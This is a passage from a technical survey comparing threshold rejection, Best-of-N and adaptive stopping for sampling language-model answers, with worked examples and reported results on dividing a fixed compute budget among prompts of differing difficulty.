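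Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, did measure accuracy. Their method assumes normally distributed scores with an unknown mean and variance. It draws three samples, updates its estimates after each further draw, and stops when the expected gain is smaller than the cost or when it reaches 32 draws. It then returns the best sample seen. Unlike plain threshold rejection, it also stops early when the scores are uniformly low, because more draws are unlikely to help. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the scorer:

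| Generator | Single attempt | BEACON | BEACON's average draws | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 32.8% | 15.8 | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 54.0% | 6.5 | 55.2% |
| Grok-3-mini | 89.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 95.5% |

Comparison with Best-of-32 favors any method that stops early, since Best-of-N with a smaller fixed N might also come within about a point of Best-of-32. Wan and colleagues therefore also set their method's cost parameter so that it drew the same average number of samples as Best-of-N, and their method was more accurate. Some of that gain may come from using samples saved on some prompts for others.

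With the Llama model, drawing in batches of eight raised BEACON's average from 15.8 draws to 19.4 but made it 2.85 times as fast. Batching also used 65% more memory. The number of rounds fell by more than a factor of 2.85, so a batch of eight must have taken roughly twice as long as a single draw.

Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches. After the first, their method estimates the quantile u of the best sample and calculates the expected improvement from n more draws:

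n/(n+1) − u + u^(n+1)/(n+1).

The expected improvement from eight more draws is 0.032 if u is 0.9 but 0.003 if u is 0.97. If the expected improvement outweighs the compute for some batch size, the method draws a second batch of the size with the largest net gain.

They simulated this with stored answers from 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set, and measured how many draws each method saved while matching the average score of Best-of-40. Drawing one answer at a time, with a threshold based on known quantiles, would save 48.75% of the draws. Drawing in two batches saved 25.0% with known quantiles and 10.1% with estimated ones. So the limit of two batches removed about half of the possible saving, and having to estimate the quantiles removed more than half of the rest.

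When they also counted waiting time, the result depended on how latency grows with batch size. With latency the same for every batch size and each second weighted as ten draws, their method reduced the weighted total of draws and waiting time by only 0.5%, so a single parallel batch is very hard to beat under those conditions. With latency proportional to batch size and each second weighted as 100 draws, it reduced the total by 28.2%, while a version that ignored how long the first batch had taken reduced it by 9.9%. These simulations assumed that latency varies widely and that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's, which favours a method that reacts to the first batch's speed.

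How well early stopping works also depends on the signal that triggers it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares stopping when a draw's score passes a threshold with stopping when one answer is far enough ahead in a majority vote. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the threshold was more accurate with about two draws on average than the vote at any budget. The threshold can stop after a single high-scoring draw, while the vote needs several draws before one answer can lead.

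*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that one early-stopping rule was less accurate on its hard problems than a fixed number of draws. The rule, which stopped when the leading answer had a sufficient margin, averaged 5.04 draws and was right 46.86% of the time. Fixed sampling was right 50.71% of the time with four draws and 54.27% with eight. Even with thresholds chosen using the test results, no setting that averaged eight draws or fewer stayed within one point of 16 fixed draws in every domain. The setting that did so with the fewest draws averaged 10.57.

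### Expensive scoring and long answers

Both procedures normally score every sample they draw. If scoring takes as much compute as generating, each draw takes twice as much compute as generation alone under either procedure, so the comparison at equal draws still holds. With a pass-or-fail scorer, capped rejection with fallback can return its last permitted draw unscored when all earlier draws have failed, because if that draw failed too, the fallback would return a failing sample anyway. At a cap of four, the running example then needs an average of 2.24 generations and 2.00 scores, compared with four of each for Best-of-4.

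The compute used for scoring matters more when choosing between better scores and more samples. Iyengar counts a call to a language-model judge as one generation and running a program's tests as zero. With the judge, a budget of 16 generations allows eight samples with one mark each, but only two samples with five marks each. In the running example, Best-of-8 with the original scorer has an accuracy of 0.620. Best-of-2 can't exceed its coverage of 0.51, even if the five marks make the scorer perfect. Threshold rejection could average 2.67 draws with five marks each, and a perfect scorer would then give it an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.632 for the original scorer. Careful scoring can therefore be worth the extra compute for threshold rejection when it isn't for Best-of-N.

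Judging an answer several times helps only if the judge's errors differ between calls. Iyengar proves that, when N is large, a majority vote of k judge calls lowers precision if it raises F by a larger factor than it raises T. Suppose that in the running example the judge gives each correct answer the same verdict on every call, while a quarter of incorrect answers pass each call with probability 0.8 and the rest never pass. One call has T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, as before. A majority of three leaves T unchanged but raises F to 0.224, so precision falls from 63% to 60% with three times as many judge calls. Real judges met Iyengar's condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

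A score that takes little compute can also reduce the number of compute-intensive checks. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies the case where a reward model gives a rough score and a compute-intensive verifier determines whether an answer is correct. Suppose the running example's scorer gives the rough score, an exact checker is the verifier, and we check a batch of four samples until one passes. This takes 2.53 checks on average in random order and 2.02 if we check the highest-scoring samples first. Accuracy is 0.76 either way, since the checker finds a correct sample whenever there is one.

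On a given prompt, if threshold rejection draws as many samples on average as best-of-N, it also generates as many tokens on average. This follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected number of tokens that threshold rejection generates is the average number of draws times the average length of a sample. The identity holds even if long answers tend to score higher or lower than short ones. A single run of threshold rejection can still generate many tokens because it had many draws, long answers or both.

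## One budget shared by many prompts

Dorner and colleagues' theorem compares threshold rejection with Best-of-N on a single prompt. The operator of a service that answers many prompts usually has one budget for all of them and wants the highest average accuracy.

If every prompt had its own threshold, set to take N draws on average, the theorem would apply to each prompt with a concave ROC curve, and therefore to the average over those prompts. Using the same threshold for all prompts, as in the GSM8K and MATH-500 tests, gives more draws to prompts whose samples tend to score low. In that case, the theorem doesn't establish whether threshold rejection is more accurate than Best-of-N.

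### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose a pass-or-fail scorer has T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 on both an easy prompt with π = 0.9 and a hard prompt with π = 0.05. Then 74% of samples score high on the easy prompt and 23% on the hard one.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rejection, draws | 1.35 | 4.35 | 2.85 |
| Threshold rejection, accuracy | 0.973 | 0.174 | 0.573 |
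| Best-of-3, draws | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best-of-3, accuracy | 0.968 | 0.100 | 0.534 |

Threshold rejection is 3.9 percentage points more accurate on average and uses slightly fewer draws. About three quarters of its draws go to the hard prompt, where most of the answers it accepts are still wrong.

Giving each prompt its own threshold, set so that each prompt used three draws, would give an average accuracy of 0.548. So about 1.4 points of the advantage come from using a fixed threshold on each prompt, and the other 2.5 from dividing the draws unevenly among prompts.

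The uneven division works well at this budget. Accuracy on the easy prompt can't rise above 0.973 with this scorer, so further draws there would be wasted. A smaller budget should go to the easy prompt first because, until it reaches that ceiling, increasing its average number of draws by one raises its accuracy by 21 points, compared with 3.7 points on the hard prompt.

If the budget is only 1.5 draws per prompt, a common threshold can meet it by also accepting about 41% of the low-scoring samples. This uses 1.18 draws on the easy prompt and 1.82 on the hard one, for an average accuracy of 0.509. Using 1.35 draws on the easy prompt and 1.65 on the hard one would raise the average accuracy to 0.523.

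### When a common threshold loses to Best-of-N

A prompt that the generator never solves can use up most of the budget. With a better scorer (T = 0.8, F = 0.02), accepting only high scores takes an average of 2.4 draws on a prompt with π = 0.5 and 50 draws on a prompt with π = 0.

To bring the average down to eight draws, a common threshold has to accept about 5% of the low-scoring samples too. The hopeless prompt still takes 13.7 of every 16 draws, and accuracy on the solvable prompt falls to 0.918, compared with 0.964 for Best-of-8. Averaged over both prompts, Best-of-8 is right 48.2% of the time and the common threshold 45.9%, even though the scorer's ROC curve on the solvable prompt is concave.

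A cap on each run prevents this. Accepting the first high-scoring sample, or the best of eight if none scores high, gives exactly the accuracy of Best-of-8, as the previous section showed. It takes an average of 2.4 draws on the solvable prompt and 7.5 on the hopeless one, or 4.9 across the two.

### What a low score says about a prompt

In these examples, the scorer treats correct and incorrect answers the same way on every prompt, so low scores suggest a low π. Reward models trained on human preferences aren't guaranteed to do this. Jacobson and colleagues point out that these models learn only relative preferences between answers to the same prompt. Using the same raw-score threshold for every prompt can therefore give a prompt extra draws for reasons unrelated to its difficulty.

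Replacing each score with its quantile among answers to the same prompt makes scores comparable across prompts. But if scores are continuous, a common quantile threshold requires the same average number of draws on every prompt, so it doesn't shift the budget between prompts. Raw scores may already be comparable if the scorer was trained to predict correctness. For such scorers, Jacobson and colleagues note that using raw scores targets average accuracy, while using quantiles targets performance relative to other answers to the same prompt.

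Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, tested a signal between the two. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate the probability that its answer would beat or tie with a fresh one. The model does this by answering "Would you do better if you started over?" Ties count in the answer's favour, so if all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, the prompt passes the threshold almost at once, whether those answers are right or wrong.

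Taking the best of 16 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 91.0%. Drawing samples until the estimated probability passed 0.98, with a cap of 16, gave 97% of that improvement with an average of 4.1 samples. When Manvi and colleagues instead used a reward model's score to decide whether to draw again, the result was not significantly better than deciding at random. They attribute this to the reward model having no information about how much the generator could improve on its own answer.

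### Which prompts benefit most from another draw

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, asks how to divide a fixed number of draws between prompts when the division has to be made in advance. If a prompt already has k draws, one more produces its first correct answer with probability

π(1−π)^k.

This is largest at π = 1/(k+1). Easier prompts have probably been solved already, and harder ones will probably stay unsolved.

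The best division follows from giving each successive draw to the prompt where this probability is highest. Let r = −log(1−π), which rises as a prompt gets easier. Ignoring the need for whole numbers, a prompt should receive

max(0, log(r/λ)/r)

draws, where the total budget determines λ. With λ = 0.05, prompts with π below about 5% get none. The number of draws peaks at 7.4 for π = 0.13 and then falls to 3.8 for π = 0.5 and 1.7 for π = 0.9. A larger budget lowers λ and moves the peak towards harder prompts.

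This analysis concerns coverage and takes no account of an imperfect scorer's mistakes. For Best-of-N with a pass-or-fail scorer, the accuracy formula from earlier gives the value of one more sample after N samples as

π(1−π)(T−F)(1−s)^(N−1).

With a perfect scorer, this reduces to Bae's expression. The table gives the gain in percentage points from a fourth sample:

| π | Perfect scorer | T = 0.8, F = 0.2 |
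|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The gain is still largest at intermediate difficulty, though the imperfect scorer moves the peak from π = 0.25 to about 0.30. This assumes that T and F are the same on every prompt. If the scorer is less reliable on hard prompts, extra samples help even less there.

### Giving harder prompts more

Many published methods give more draws to harder prompts. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation between inputs and found at least 13 that do this without limiting the draws spent on hopeless prompts. One of these methods keeps drawing until an answer meets a confidence threshold, which is threshold rejection with the same threshold for every prompt.

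To measure what such rules lose, Bae used large pools of stored answers and an average budget of 16 draws per prompt. The best rule from the surveyed papers gives each prompt enough draws to reach 95% coverage, up to a cap. That takes 9 draws at π = 0.3 and 59 at π = 0.05. The rule received the true value of π for every prompt, so poor estimates of difficulty can't explain its failures. The table compares its coverage with that of the best possible division:

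| Prompts and generator | Average π | Best possible gain over equal division (points) | Share of that gain the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 | 93% |

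When nearly all the prompts are hard, nearly all of them reach the cap, so the rule divides the budget almost equally. The best division gives most of the budget to the few prompts the generator has a reasonable chance of solving.

Whether a set of prompts counts as hard depends on both the budget and π. The rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when the average number of draws times the average π was 4 or more, and at most 13% when that product was 1.5 or less. No set had a product between 1.5 and 4. In the paper on drawing until an answer meets a confidence threshold, the product was between 9 and 14, so its rule was probably close to the best division of the budget for its prompts.

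The best division also changes if the goal is a high average reward instead of correct answers. Bae finds that the possible gain then depends mainly on how much the improvement from extra samples varies across prompts. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a budget with this goal. In its main experiments, it uses three quarters of the budget to estimate the distribution of rewards on each of five prompts, then gives the rest to the prompts with the largest expected gains. It beat equal division in more than 75% of batches for every combination of generator and reward model tested. These results do not show that more answers were correct.

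### Knowing which prompts are solvable

If a checker can confirm a correct answer, the budget does not have to be divided among the prompts in advance. Once a prompt is solved, the remaining draws go to the others. The simplest policy is round-robin, which gives each unsolved prompt one draw in turn.

Without information about individual prompts, no policy improves on round-robin. Prompts with the same number of failures are indistinguishable, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. In Bae's simulations, no policy without such information beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points.

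Past results from a similar model made a large difference. With Pythia-1.4B on MATH and 16 draws per problem, round-robin solved 14% of the problems, while Thompson Sampling solved 27% starting from another Pythia model's success rates on the same problems. Thompson Sampling draws a plausible value of π for each prompt from the current estimates, tries the prompt with the highest value, and updates the estimates after each result. Two other standard policies did about as well with the same information.

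Bae added noise to these starting estimates to find out how accurate they have to be. The gain was 12.2 points when the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true success rates, fell to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.67, and disappeared between 0.3 and 0.4. When strong language models estimated difficulty from the problem text, the correlations were only 0.36–0.40 for the Pythia models, and the estimates raised the share of problems solved by at most 1.7 points.

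Imperfect information can also reduce the number of problems solved when most prompts are easy. On one set of mathematics problems, round-robin solved 91%, while Thompson Sampling with another model's history solved 4.2 percentage points fewer because it used the estimates to allocate draws and gave too few to some of the few problems still unsolved. Mixing the history with the overall distribution of success rates reduced or removed such losses.

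### False acceptances use up the prompts

These gains also require a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer. On the four hard prompt sets that Bae tested, the gain from Thompson Sampling shrank by about 40% on average when F was 2%, and was at most 0.6 points when F was 5%. When the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, the gain barely shrank and sometimes grew.

Accepting a wrong answer ends work on that prompt. With Pythia-1.4B, F = 0.05 and 16 draws per problem, round-robin solved 13% of the problems and accepted a wrong answer on another 79%. That left only about 8% of the problems on which a better policy could use the remaining draws. In the two-prompt example, F is 0.2, so threshold rejection soon accepts an answer to the hard prompt, and that answer is wrong 83% of the time.

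If T and F are the same for every prompt and an accepted answer is final, scorer errors don't change which prompts to try first. Each draw produces an accepted correct answer with probability πT, so the best order still runs from the highest π to the lowest. The errors do change how much following that order helps.

Learned scorers often make too many errors for reallocation to help. Bae tested stored reward-model scores on problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved less than 30% of the time, with a budget of two draws per problem. On MATH-500, Thompson Sampling gained 2.5 points over round-robin with a perfect checker and 1.1–1.7 points with the most informative reward model. On GPQA, it lost 2.7 points even with a perfect checker, because the history from a larger Llama model poorly predicted which problems the smaller one could solve.

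### Planning from a labelled pilot

The difficulty of each new prompt may be unknown, but a service can measure a sample of similar prompts and choose one plan for all of them. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, does this by choosing which generators to use, how many samples to draw, and either how many judge calls to make on each sample or what threshold to apply.

The planner starts from a pilot, usually 32 samples per prompt, each labeled correct or incorrect. From these it estimates how π varies between prompts, how often the scorer accepts correct and incorrect answers, and how strongly errors are correlated across generators and across repeated judge calls. It then uses exact formulas to predict the accuracy of every plan within the budget and picks the best.

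Iyengar tested the planner on public data from mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents. Half of the prompts in each set served as the pilot and the other half as the test. *Regret* is the difference in accuracy between the chosen plan and the plan that turned out to be best on the test prompts. The planner's average regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, if the best-suited version is used for each type of scorer. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting:

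| Fixed rule | Setting | Regret of the rule | Regret of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest generator | MATH, simulated scorer | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Judge each answer once | GPQA | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Judge each answer nine times | GPQA | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Accept scores of at least 0.5 | SWE-Bench Verified | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The rule of always using the strongest generator did badly on MATH because a small budget was too small for even one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule returned nothing. With a budget of four units, where a sample from an 8-billion-parameter model uses one unit, the planner drew three samples from the smaller model and reached 36%.

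The planner can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, its worst prediction at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but its choices lost only 0.5 points. Errors that differ between plans can lead to worse choices. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scorer is more lenient on easy software issues. A version of the planner that ignored this chose too strict a threshold at 16 attempts, and its average regret was 2.4 points. When the program chose between the two versions automatically, the regret was 0.6 points.

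### A fixed threshold with few attempts

The software issues also show how a threshold can reduce accuracy when there is no second draw. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of them. When Iyengar returned a patch only if its score was at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there were no other patches to replace them.

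The planner used no threshold for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring patch did better than every threshold tested. At 16 attempts, it did 4.4 points better than the best threshold.

This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues' theorem. The threshold methods here made a fixed number of attempts, chose at random among the patches the scorer accepted, and returned nothing if it accepted none. They did not stop early to save attempts or keep drawing until a patch passed.

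### Moving saved draws to other prompts

With a pass-or-fail scorer, drawing more samples after the first acceptance can't improve the expected accuracy on that prompt. Iyengar applied this to CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the scorer. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same accuracy as running the fixed plan in full, while using 5–25% less of the budget.

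Giving the savings to unresolved problems then raised accuracy from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget. Averaged over four budgets, stopping and pooling the savings added about 0.4 points. A version that also used each rejection to decide which problem and generator to try next added 0.56 points, matching the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

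The gains were small because most of these problems were too hard for every generator, so the saved draws rarely produced a correct program. The public tests also accepted few wrong programs. Iyengar simulated these policies from measured success and error rates. The policy for choosing the next problem does not account for the risk that a false acceptance will end work on a problem that another draw might have solved.
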